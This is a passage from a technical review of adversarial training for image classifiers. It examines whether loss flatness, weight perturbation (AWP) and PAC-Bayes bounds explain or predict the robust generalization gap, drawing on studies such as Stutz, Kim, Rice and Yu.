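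A test on held-out images can bound such a network's error under a particular attack without PAC-Bayes. Wu and colleagues' network trained without AWP misclassified 57 per cent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under PGD. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95 per cent confidence that its error on new images under the same attack is below about 58 per cent. The same calculation works for a network trained with AWP, regardless of how flat the loss is. According to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

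Flatness may still contribute to Mustafa and colleagues' bounds, because their networks must perform well with noise added to the weights. For CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues report a prior covariance of 0.01 to 0.015 for each weight. Even if 0.01 is the standard deviation rather than the variance, the noise on 41 million weights has a length of 64. An AWP shift with $\gamma=0.005$ would be that long only if the weight vector had a length of 12,800. The relevant flatness is therefore tolerance of large random noise, while AWP trains against small shifts in the worst direction.

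An observation by Mustafa and colleagues hints that the network's tolerance to weight noise matters. In their early experiments, the prior often reached a training error close to zero, but the posterior's error stayed at about 50 per cent. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, largely fixed this, and a rate of 20 per cent gave the best bounds. They suspect that the prior had overfitted. Another possible explanation is that the network could not tolerate the weight noise until dropout flattened its loss. Training the prior with AWP and comparing the bounds at the same prior variance would test this more directly, but they did not try it.

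## Whether flatness predicts the robust generalization gap across trained models

A bound above 100 per cent can't certify a network, but its sharpness term might still rank trained networks by their robust generalization gap. Several groups have tested this by training many networks, measuring how flat the robust loss is around each one, and comparing that with its gap. Their results conflict, largely because they used different measures on different sets of networks.

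### Measuring flatness under attack

The robust loss at shifted weights is the loss on the worst images for those weights, and an attack computed before the shift does not produce those images. For example, suppose a linear classifier has a weight vector of length 1 and gives an image a score of 1.2, where any positive score is correct. The worst perturbation of length 1 lowers the score to 0.2. If we add random noise of length 1 to thousands of weights, the noise is almost perpendicular to both the image and the old weight vector, so the score of the old adversarial image stays at about 0.2. But the weight vector is now 1.41 long, and a new attack lowers the score from 1.2 to −0.21. The classifier is no longer robust on this image, yet the loss looks flat when measured with the old adversarial image.

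In 2020, Wu and colleagues said this error was why two earlier studies, by Prabhu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, had failed to link flatness with robust generalization. Wu and colleagues instead ran a new PGD attack at every point as they moved the weights along a random direction, which they scaled to the norm of each filter in the network. Ten different directions gave curves of similar shape.

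The average-case and worst-case measures of Stutz and colleagues (2021) also use a new attack for each weight change. For the worst case, they searched for the most damaging weight change and the most damaging images together. Flatness of the ordinary loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with the robust loss on test images, compared with 0.85 for flatness of the robust loss.

Rescaling a network hardly affected either measure, because both limit weight changes relative to the size of the weights. When the researchers halved or doubled the network's convolutional weights, the worst-case measure stayed at about 6.5. The average-case measure varied between 1.21 and 1.36, which they attributed to random sampling. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian did not track robustness across training methods.

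Stutz and colleagues computed both measures on test images, but a PAC-Bayes bound uses the sharpness of the training loss.

### How a hidden factor distorts a correlation

A common way to compare a measure with the gap is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Take every pair of networks and check whether the sharper one also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

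The rank correlation is 1 if sharpness ranks the networks in the same order as the gap, −1 if it ranks them in the reverse order, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. In this invented example, six networks differ in training length and batch size.

| Epochs | Batch size | Sharpness | Robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 1 | 12 |
| 100 | 128 | 2 | 11 |
| 100 | 256 | 3 | 10 |
| 200 | 64 | 4 | 42 |
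| 200 | 128 | 5 | 41 |
| 200 | 256 | 6 | 40 |

Among networks trained for the same time, the sharper one always has the smaller gap, so $\tau$ is −1. But longer training raises both sharpness and gap. In all nine pairs that mix the two training lengths, the sharper network has the larger gap. The other six pairs show the opposite, so the overall $\tau$ is $(9-6)/15=0.2$. If sharpness and gap were unrelated at each training length, the overall $\tau$ would still be about 0.6 because of those nine pairs. Comparing only networks with the same batch size gives a $\tau$ of 1.

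### Flatness within one run and across five methods

Wu and colleagues found that, within a single run of adversarial training, the loss surface was very flat up to the epoch with the best test robustness, while the robust generalization gap was small. After that epoch, the surface became sharper as the gap grew. They found the same trend with two other architectures, two other datasets, two other learning-rate schedules and L2-bounded attacks.

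They also compared plain adversarial training with TRADES, MART, RST (which adds unlabelled images) and early stopping. Plain adversarial training had the largest gap and the least flat loss, and across all five methods, the smaller the gap, the flatter the loss. Two rankings of five methods would match by chance once in 120 times.

This evidence comes from plots, which can't separate flatness from other things that change at the same time. Within a training run, anything that grows after the learning rate drops, including the number of epochs, will correlate with the gap. The comparison across methods has a similar problem if some methods simply fit the attacked training images less closely.

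Early stopping had the flattest loss and the smallest gap of the five, but not the highest test robustness. Training stopped at around epoch 100, when the network classified only about 60 per cent of the attacked training images correctly. The gap is the difference between training and test robustness, so even a network that fails on every attacked image has a gap of zero. Wu and colleagues concluded that a flatter loss improves test robustness only if training robustness is also high.

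### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Stutz and colleagues tested a much larger and more varied set of networks. They trained just over 70 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, varying the training method, batch size, weight decay, learning-rate schedule, activation function, label noise and data augmentation. They added eight networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Across the networks they trained, average-case flatness had a linear correlation of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.87 with the robust loss on test images. For worst-case flatness, which is closer to what AWP targets, the linear correlation was only 0.54.

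The worst-case measure was also less stable. Retraining the baseline with the same method lowered it from 6.49 to 5.1. The relation with robust loss was clearest for the smallest weight changes tested, although AWP was one of the outliers there. The relation was weaker at AWP's usual size of 0.005.

These correlations are with the robust loss on test images, not with the gap. Stutz and colleagues plotted the gap against average-case flatness and found that flatter networks generally had smaller gaps. Their summary of 19 training methods lists robust error on training and test images. The values in that summary give a Kendall's $\tau$ between sharpness and the gap in robust error of 0.67 for the average-case measure and 0.44 for the worst-case one.

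However, the robust error on the training images predicts the gap better than either measure. Its $\tau$ with the gap is −0.91, so a network that fits the attacked training images better nearly always has a larger gap. This is partly because the gap is test error minus training error, and training error varies by 45 points across the 19 methods while test error varies by only 14. Most of the variation in the gap therefore comes from training error. Since training error alone ranks the networks' gaps almost correctly, flatness can add little to the prediction.

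| Robust error on training images | Networks | $\tau$, average-case sharpness and gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3–11% | 7 | 0.14 |
| 16–21% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 30–48% | 9 | 0.11 |
| All | 19 | 0.67 |

The groups are small, so a moderate correlation within them could easily go unnoticed. Holding training error fixed may also remove a real effect. If a flat loss shrinks the gap by keeping the network from fitting the attacked images too closely, flatness works through training error. But the same table would arise if anything that limits the fit, such as strong regularization, also happened to flatten the loss.

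Some results are hard to explain if flatness causes a smaller gap. Label smoothing cut average-case sharpness from 1.21 to 0.65, but the gap went from 52 points to 53. A batch size of 8 roughly halved the gap, from 52 points to 27, although the network was sharper than the baseline on both measures. Among the eight RobustBench networks, all early-stopped, $\tau$ with the gap is −0.04 for average-case sharpness and −0.25 for worst-case sharpness. As a group, these networks are flatter and more robust than the ones Stutz and colleagues trained, but flatness doesn't predict which of them have smaller gaps.

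### A test on 1,344 networks

The largest test so far in this literature came in 2023 from Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 in every combination of eight settings:

- architecture (ResNet-18 and two WideResNets)
- training method (ordinary, plain adversarial, TRADES or MART)
- attack steps during training (one or ten)
- optimizer (plain gradient descent or AWP)
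- batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- data augmentation (on or off)
- extra training data (with or without)
- early stopping (with or without)

Their gaps under a ten-step PGD attack ranged from 0 to 70 points.

They computed every measure on the training images. One flatness measure, from PAC-Bayes, is the inverse of the largest Gaussian noise level that raises the training error by less than 10 points. (They write in the appendix that a higher value means a flatter loss, but under the formula it means a sharper one.) Another is worst-case sharpness, estimated with a single ascent step, both unscaled and scaled to the size of the weights. They computed these on both unaltered and attacked images. The attacked versions appear to reuse fixed adversarial images, so they may contain the error that Wu and colleagues had criticized. The average-case measure from Stutz and colleagues runs a new attack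 for each weight change.

The table gives $\tau$ between each measure and the robust gap. A positive value in the sharpness rows means that sharper networks tend to have larger gaps, as one would expect from the argument for AWP. The middle column covers only networks with a robust training cross-entropy of at most 1.5, which excludes those that are not robust even on their training images. For the last column, Kim and colleagues sorted the networks into narrow bands of robust training cross-entropy and averaged $\tau$ over the bands.

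| Measure | All networks | Robust on training images | Similar robust training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes sharpness, unaltered images | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness, attacked images | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| One-step sharpness, unaltered images | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| One-step sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Scaled one-step sharpness, unaltered images | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
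| Scaled one-step sharpness, attacked images | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average-case sharpness | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Robust training cross-entropy | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.12 |
| Length of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Only PAC-Bayes sharpness on attacked images has a clearly positive correlation, and Kim and colleagues trace it to a difference between robust and non-robust networks. If PGD already fools a network on more than 90 per cent of its training images, noise cannot raise the error by another 10 points, so the network scores as extremely flat. Its robust generalization gap is also close to zero, because it fails on nearly all test images too. Such networks create a correlation that does not reflect good generalization. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.26, and among networks with similar training loss it is negative.

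Kim and colleagues suspected that hidden factors were distorting the overall figures, so they also fixed one setting at a time and let the others vary. This hardly improved the results for the flatness measures. Whichever setting they fixed, the mean $\tau$ was between −0.38 and −0.10 for average-case sharpness, between −0.23 and −0.06 for one-step sharpness on attacked images, and between 0.30 and 0.63 for PAC-Bayes sharpness on attacked images.

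They also did the reverse, varying one setting while holding the other seven fixed. When the only difference was whether training used AWP, the mean $\tau$ was 0.08 for one-step sharpness on attacked images and −0.21 for average-case sharpness. If AWP narrowed the gap by lowering these measures, both figures should be strongly positive. The results varied widely between comparisons, with standard deviations of 0.77 and 0.68. Kim and colleagues take such spreads as a sign that the gap is very sensitive to the training settings. Some of the spread comes from the method of comparison, though. A comparison between one and ten attack steps involves only two networks, so its $\tau$ can only be 1 or −1.

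### Why the large study and the smaller ones disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tried to predict different things. When Kim and colleagues compared average-case sharpness with test robustness instead of the gap, $\tau$ was −0.42, so sharper networks tended to be less robust, which agrees with Stutz and colleagues. These networks also tended to have smaller gaps, because many of them were not robust on the training images either.

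The choice of networks matters for the same reason. Stutz and colleagues used adversarial training throughout. Kim and colleagues used ordinary training for 192 of their networks, one seventh of the total, and trained others against a one-step attack, which can leave a network defenceless against PGD. Excluding the non-robust networks moved the correlation for average-case sharpness from −0.36 to −0.15, still far from the 0.67 in Stutz and colleagues' summary.

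Whether one measures flatness on training or test images probably accounts for much of the rest. With two classes and the loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, an overfitted network might have a margin of 8 on an attacked training image and −4 on an attacked test image. A weight change that lowers both margins by 1 raises the training loss by 0.0006 and the test loss by 0.99, so the network looks flat on training images and sharp on test images. Robust overfitting widens this contrast because it makes a network more confident on the training images and often confidently wrong on new ones. One would therefore expect test sharpness to rise with the robust generalization gap and training sharpness to fall.

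Kim and colleagues' results for early stopping fit this account. Among networks trained without early stopping that were robust on their training images, those with low one-step sharpness had large gaps. With early stopping, the correlation between sharpness and the gap was close to zero. The account is incomplete because Stutz and colleagues also measured average-case flatness on training images and found that it still predicted the robust test loss, though with more scatter. Their random weight changes were up to half of each layer's norm, large enough to disturb even confident predictions. Kim and colleagues used the same size for the average-case measure but a much smaller, fixed radius of 0.1 for one-step sharpness.

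The strongest correlations in favour of flatness involve test images, but the bound contains the flatness of the training loss, so these correlations don't directly support the PAC-Bayes argument.

### Measures that did better

In Kim and colleagues' study, the best single predictor of the gap was the robust cross-entropy on training images. The average margin on attacked training images, measured in probabilities, did equally well, with a $\tau$ of 0.79. Both mainly measure how closely a network has fitted the attacked images. Test robustness was highest at a robust training cross-entropy between 0.5 and 1, so a lower training loss was not always better.

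Among networks with similar training loss, the length of the input gradient best predicted the gap, at −0.35. Networks whose loss on training images changed faster with the input tended to have smaller gaps. This direction is consistent with Farnia and colleagues' bound, which becomes looser when input gradients are short. However, their bound depends on the shortest gradient, while Kim and colleagues measured the average. Path norm, which squares all the weights and adds up the network's outputs for an input of ones, also kept some of its predictive value.

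The norms behind the spectral bounds had mixed results. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms had a $\tau$ of 0.37 among networks with the same architecture but only 0.18 overall, because its typical size differs greatly between architectures. The product of the spectral norms was not a good predictor under any condition tested.

Flatness may still help predict the gap when combined with other measures. Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas to some of the networks and tested them on the rest. With robust training cross-entropy alone, the mean $\tau$ was 0.72. Adding the input gradient raised it to 0.77, and also adding a version of PAC-Bayes sharpness on attacked images raised it to 0.81. This sharpness measure helped even though, on its own, it ranked networks with similar training loss slightly backwards.

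They also examined more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margin measures and the input gradient predicted the gap on all three datasets. All of these results use gaps measured with PGD. They also measured the gap with AutoAttack for 30 of the RobustBench networks, and it was almost proportional to the PGD gap, with two exceptions.

### The Weight-Curvature Index

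The Weight-Curvature Index combines the norm of each layer with its Hessian trace, so it might predict the robust generalization gap where flatness alone does not. In the 2024 version of their paper, Xu and Zhang reported a strong correlation between the index and the gap. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, and plotted the index beside the gaps in robust loss and robust error. The curves followed similar trends, especially during robust overfitting. The layer norms determined the index early in training, and the Hessian trace determined it after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

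These training curves have the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' evidence from a single run, since many quantities rise after epoch 100. The index also fluctuated strongly from epoch to epoch, and Xu and Zhang called this fluctuation poorly understood. A harder test would check whether the index can rank finished networks with similar training loss by their robust generalization gap. Xu and Zhang's revised paper cites Kim and colleagues for the view that no single measure is a universal, reliable indicator of robust generalization.

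### The same question in ordinary training

Generalization measures have also proved unreliable in tests without an attacker. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued against judging a measure by its average performance, because a good average can hide complete failure in some settings. They instead judged each measure by its worst environment, where an environment is a family of networks that differ in a particular way. No measure they tested was reliable in every environment.

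*Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*, a position paper from October 2025, adds that small changes to training can greatly alter a measure while barely affecting the network. One of its examples is path norm, which was one of the better predictors in Kim and colleagues' study. A correlation found with one learning rate or optimizer may therefore not hold with another.

The most favourable recent evidence is still Cheng and colleagues' finding that when one network was lower than another in both sharpness and complexity, it rarely had the larger generalization gap. Kim and colleagues tested flatness and norms mostly one at a time, so their negative results don't rule out a similar pattern under attack. They have published their trained networks, so others could repeat Cheng and colleagues' pairwise comparison for the robust gap.

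## Which training changes shrink the gap, and whether the bounds foresee them

Correlations across trained networks do not show whether making a network flatter would improve it. Experiments that change one part of training give better evidence, but they have two outcomes, the robust generalization gap and test robustness, which can move in different directions. If a change shrinks the gap by 30 points but also lowers training robustness by 30 points, test robustness stays the same.

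Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with penalties of different strengths on the size of the weights. Under the strongest penalties, the training and test curves matched and the gap disappeared, but test robustness was worse than under weaker penalties because the network could no longer fit the attacked training images.

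### Early stopping

The same study named robust overfitting and measured how much it raises test error. A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had a robust test error of 43.2 per cent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and 51.4 per cent at the end of training. The error rose by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, by 6.6 on a dataset of house numbers, and by 22.8 when a public ImageNet model was trained further. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the rise, and they increased the robust error at the best epoch.

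The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose that epoch for a PreAct ResNet-18 and got a robust test error of 46.9 per cent. Choosing it on the test set would have given 46.7 per cent. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also reached a robust error of 42.3 per cent, matching the 43.4 per cent published for TRADES under the same attack. The published TRADES result also came from an early epoch, and the error of TRADES rose to about 50 per cent when the team trained to the end. Early stopping therefore accounts for part of the progress that researchers had credited to new loss functions.

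Early stopping shrinks the gap mostly by lowering robustness on the training images. For the network with the 41-point gap in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the gap was about 34 points smaller near the best epoch, and 24 of those points came from lower training robustness. The sharpness term moves in the same direction as the gap, since early-stopped networks are flatter.

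*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still finds robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, though it is milder when the attack can change each colour value by at most 2/255 instead of 8/255. Here too, the bound can explain the difference only through the weights or the sharpness.

Network width is a harder test for the bounds. Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their WideResNet, which gives it roughly four times as many weights. At AWP's perturbation size, this doubles the complexity term in both Wu and colleagues' bound and the SAM theorem. Yet robust test error fell from 51.4 to 48.8 per cent at the end of training and from 43.2 to 41.8 per cent at the best epoch. Anyone who used the bounds to choose a width would have picked the narrower network, which had the higher error, though this result doesn't contradict either theorem.

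### What AWP adds to early stopping

Wu and colleagues report two kinds of improvement from AWP on CIFAR-10, both under a 20-step PGD attack. At the last epoch, AWP raised the test robustness of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 44.44 to 54.73 per cent. At the best epoch, it raised it from 52.79 to 55.39 per cent. The final gain is 10.3 points and the gain at the best epoch only 2.6, so about three quarters of the final gain consists of overfitting that no longer happens. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because the perturbation size $\gamma$ was 0.01 for the last-epoch figure and 0.005 for the best-epoch one.)

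Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* and got similar numbers. AWP added 9.6 points at the last epoch and 3.2 at the best one. They concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting.

They also varied the perturbation from one eighth to eight times its usual size. Small perturbations raised the robustness of the best epoch somewhat, while large ones lowered it considerably. They attribute the drop to the network's limited capacity, since resisting large weight shifts leaves less of it for resisting altered images. This fits Wu and colleagues' sweep, in which both training and test robustness fell at $\gamma=0.02$.

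On one dataset, AWP raised the network's peak robust accuracy but made the later decline worse. On house numbers with attacks of limited Euclidean length, Wu and colleagues' network peaked at 66.9 per cent without AWP and ended at 65.0. With AWP it peaked at 72.6 and ended at 67.7. The decline grew from 1.8 points to 4.8, and Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in their repeat, with declines of 1.5 and 4.4 points. AWP must therefore have some benefit besides preventing robust overfitting, at least on this dataset.

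AWP's best-epoch gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller under stronger attacks. With AutoAttack, Stutz and colleagues measured a robust test error of 54.6 per cent for plain adversarial training at its best epoch and 53.6 per cent with AWP. They used 1,000 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the difference could easily be chance. For Wu and colleagues' WideResNet, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.4 points with plain adversarial training, 3.1 with TRADES, and only 0.5 with RST, which already uses 500,000 unlabelled images.

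AWP may also tighten the spectral bounds, though Wu and colleagues did not design it to. They plotted the weights of their networks and found smaller ones in the deeper layers after training with AWP. Smaller layer norms would tighten the bounds, provided the robust margins did not shrink as much. The plots show neither the spectral norms nor the margins, so they do not settle whether the bounds tightened.

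### Easy and hard training images

Yu and colleagues also asked which images in a batch should determine AWP's weight shift. They sorted the attacked images by current loss and computed the shift from only those within a chosen range. Using low-loss images was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using high-loss images did not stop it and lowered test robustness.

Their own method therefore ignores every image whose loss is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.7, so the method ignores an image if the network gives the correct class a probability below 18 per cent. With a PreAct ResNet-18, test robustness under PGD was 58.6 per cent at the best epoch and 58.0 at the last, compared with 55.5 and 54.6 for AWP. Some of this advantage may be specific to the attack. On a WideResNet the method beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under the Carlini–Wagner attack,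 which maximizes a different loss. With TRADES added to each method, the advantage was larger under Carlini–Wagner (2.2 points) than under PGD (1.3 points).

A bound on average flatness gives no reason to expect any of this. Expected sharpness is an average over all training images, so limiting the rise in loss on a hard image lowers it as much as an equal reduction on an easy one. With cross-entropy, hard images contribute more to the rise in loss in the worst direction. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one probability $p$. A weight shift that lowers the margin by a small amount $m$ then raises the loss by about $(1-p)\,m$. For an easy image with a loss of 0.1, $p$ is 0.905 and the rise is $0.095\,m$. For a hard image with a loss of 3, $p$ is 0.05 and the rise is $0.95\,m$, ten times as much. The quickest way to reduce worst-case sharpness would be to work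 on the hard images, but Yu and colleagues found that doing so did not help.

The theorem's own 0-1 loss does a little better. If the attacker already fools the network on an image, the loss is 1 and noise on the weights cannot raise it, so the hardest images contribute nothing to sharpness. But the easiest images contribute almost nothing either, because small noise rarely changes the answer on them, so sharpness comes almost entirely from images near the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues believe that keeping the network from memorizing easy images is what matters, but neither version of sharpness distinguishes a memorized image from one the network has learned to classify for good reasons.

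### Weight penalties, averaging and more data

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on the PreAct ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last row is for training with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives each method's robust test error under PGD, in per cent, at its best setting.

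| Method | End of training | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| Weight decay | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Additional images | 47.1 | 40.2 |

(For weight decay, the paper prints 51.4 in another place, but the 8.8-point rise it reports there fits 55.2.)

None of these methods beat early stopping when used without it, and only the additional images brought a large improvement when combined with it. The final error with additional images looks unimpressive because it fluctuated by almost 10 points between late epochs.

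The bounds do tighten with more data. Going from 50,000 to 550,000 examples divides the complexity term by $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, if the KL divergence stays the same. For the ResNet-18 with AWP-sized noise, this reduces the term from 8,500 to about 2,600. However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the new images come from a different collection and some of their labels are wrong.

The case for weight decay is weaker. At a fixed noise level, a smaller $\|w\|^2$ lowers the KL divergence, but with batch normalization the convolutional weights can shrink while the predictions barely change. If the noise scales with the weights, as Wu and colleagues assume, the complexity term is constant, so weight decay does not affect it.

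Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses it for prediction. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) cites earlier work in which averaging led to flatter minima and better adversarial generalization. Stutz and colleagues' measurements from 2021 support only the better generalization. Averaging cut the final robust test error from 62.8 to 60.0 per cent, but average-case sharpness rose from 1.21 to 1.28. The rise is less surprising given that even their slowest setting covered only about 400 steps, or one epoch, so by the end it was averaging weights that had already overfitted.

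Decentralizing the training can also flatten the loss. In *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), decentralized training tended to produce flatter models than centralized training when the attacks were mild. The paper also raises the question of whether flatter models are always more robust.

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) propose a theory that flatness explains why augmentation improves robustness. They argue that a low loss on slightly altered images implies a low loss at slightly altered weights. An augmentation that often produces images close to the originals should therefore flatten the loss and improve robustness to many kinds of change in the data. One of their theorems compares the sharpest perfect solution on the augmented data with the sharpest one on the original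 data, but training may not find either solution.

They tested five augmentations on a WideResNet with ordinary rather than adversarial training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, including the error under PGD attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

| Augmentation | PAC-Bayes sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166.7 | 10.3 | 77.7 |
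| AugMix | 116.7 | 7.4 | 70.7 |
| RandAugment | 113.7 | 7.3 | 76.3 |
| PixMix | 105.3 | 9.2 | 65.2 |
| DeepAugment | 66.9 | 11.1 | 91.1 |
| StyleAugment | 122.8 | 19.8 | 91.1 |

All five augmentations lowered the PAC-Bayes measure, but two of them, DeepAugment and StyleAugment, made the network much easier to attack, and one of those two had the lowest value. Worst-case sharpness correctly predicted whether each augmentation would raise or lower robustness. Yoo and Yoon attribute the PAC-Bayes measure's failures to those two augmentations producing almost no images close to the originals on the CIFAR data.

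These results are weak evidence about adversarially trained networks. When the attack limited the change to each colour value instead, every network failed on more than 98 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. The comparison also leaves out robustness on the training images, so it doesn't measure the robust generalization gap.

### The changes side by side

The table uses Stutz and colleagues' results to compare many changes against one baseline, a ResNet-18 that ends training with a robust test error of 62.8 per cent and a gap of 52.1 points. A positive change in test robustness is an improvement, and the best-epoch column compares each network with the baseline at its own best epoch. Three entries come from other experiments. The gap for early stopping is approximate and comes from Wu and colleagues' network, the row on width uses Rice and colleagues' WideResNets, and the last row compares Yu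 and colleagues' method with AWP.

| Change | Term it should act on | Predicted gap | Change in gap | Final test robustness | Best-epoch test robustness | Change in the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Sharpness | Smaller | About −34 | +8.2 | Same network | Sharpness lower |
| AWP | Worst-case sharpness | Smaller | −40.9 | +8.5 | +1.0 | 6.48 to 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD | Expected sharpness | Smaller | −39.6 | +4.2 | −2.3 | 1.21 to 0.28 |
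| Weight averaging | Expected sharpness | Smaller | −2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 | 1.21 to 1.28 |
| AutoAugment | Expected sharpness | Smaller | −46.0 | +8.8 | +1.1 | 1.21 to 0.49 |
| Stronger weight decay | Weight norm | Smaller | −26.8 | +4.7 | −0.2 | Not measured |
| Weight clipping | Weight norm | Smaller | −34.6 | +6.3 | −1.9 | Not measured |
| Unlabelled images | Number of examples | Smaller | −46.4 | +13.9 | +5.7 | KL divergence not measured |
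| Double width | Number of weights | Larger | No figure | +2.6 | +1.4 | KL divergence not measured |
| Perturbation from easy images only | Worst-case sharpness | No smaller than with AWP | No figure | +3.4 | +3.0 | Not measured |

(Entropy-SGD is an optimizer that looks for wide regions of low loss, AutoAugment applies a learned set of image transformations, and weight clipping caps the size of every weight.)

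The bounds predict the right direction of change in every case with a figure for the gap. This is a weak test, because each change regularizes training in some way and almost any regularizer would shrink a gap of 52 points. In the AWP row, a 32.4-point fall in training robustness accounts for four fifths of the reduction in the gap.

The size of the change in sharpness poorly predicts the benefit. Entropy-SGD flattened the average-case loss more than AutoAugment did, but AutoAugment had the smaller gap and the higher test robustness. The sharpness figures are also for test images, not training images.

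At the best epoch, most of the differences disappear. The baseline had a robust test error of 54.6 per cent, and 17 of the other 18 methods in Stutz and colleagues' summary lay between 53.0 and 57.8. The exception was training with extra unlabelled images, at 48.9. With early stopping, those images would therefore help far more than any of the flattening methods in this comparison.

### Changing flatness at a fixed training robustness

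Testing whether flatness itself matters requires changing it without changing how well the network fits the attacked training images. Five of Stutz and colleagues' networks happen to have similar robust training errors, so comparing them gives a first indication.

| Method | Robust training error (%) | Gap (points) | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 43.1 | 11.2 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
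| Unlabelled images | 43.2 | 5.7 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Self-supervision | 45.0 | 12.1 | 0.33 | 2.63 |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1 | 12.5 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| AutoAugment | 47.9 | 6.1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The network with the lowest average-case sharpness has the largest gap, and the one with the highest has nearly the smallest. The network trained with AWP and the one trained with unlabelled images have almost the same training error and average-case sharpness, but their test errors differ by 5.4 points, about 2.4 standard errors. Worst-case sharpness is lower in the two networks with small gaps than in the three with larger gaps. But both networks with small gaps were trained with methods that change the training data, so the data may have caused the low sharpness and the small gap independently.

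Another rough comparison is between AWP and early stopping. At the end of training, Stutz and colleagues' AWP network had a training error of 43 per cent and a test error of 54.3 per cent. Plain adversarial training had a test error of 54.6 per cent at its best epoch. If its training error at that epoch was near 40 per cent, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, AWP barely lowered the test error at equal training robustness. However, the two experiments used different attacks and settings, and AWP's gain of 2.6 points at the best epoch in Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that it does help.

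A proper experiment would train one architecture in four ways: with AWP, with an unrelated flattening method, with a penalty that makes the loss sharper, and with none of these. It would compare the networks when each reaches the same robust training error, for example 40 per cent. Their robust cross-entropy on the training images should also match, because networks with equal error can differ in confidence. The experiment would then measure sharpness on those images, with a new attack for every weight change. Because training robustness is fixed, a smaller gap would mean higher test robustness. If both flattening methods improved test robustness in proportion to how much they flattened the loss, and the sharpening penalty lowered it, flatness would be the likely cause. If only AWP helped, it would probably work in some other way. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about half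 a percentage point, so a few repeated runs could detect a difference of two points.

None of the studies above did this for adversarial training, though other studies may have. Kim and colleagues came close when they switched AWP on and off with seven other settings fixed, but they let training robustness vary.

Han and colleagues tried something similar in ordinary training in 2025. They made the loss sharper to see whether this delayed generalization in networks that first memorize their training data and only later generalize. Their flatness measure multiplies the top-layer trace that Wang and colleagues penalize by the squared norm of the top-layer weights. Opazo (2026) found a flaw in this measure in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. Adding the same number to the weights of every class can change the squared norm without changing the predictions. With one input and two classes,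 the weights 0 and 1 give the same probabilities as 10 and 11, but the squared norm is 1 in the first case and 221 in the second.

This affects training as well as measurement. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with practically identical predictions but very different values of the measure, and trained each network for one step with Han and colleagues' regularizer. The predictions diverged in every pair, but stayed practically identical when the regularizer used a corrected measure that ignores the shared part of the weights.

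Opazo also ran five longer experiments on CIFAR-10 with the original regularizer. It lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average. Accuracy recovered after the regularizer was removed, but planned changes to the optimizer took effect at the same time. To count as a delay in generalization alone, a run had to memorize the training data and still fall at least ten points behind in test accuracy. No run did both, since three only memorized the data and the other two only fell that far behind.
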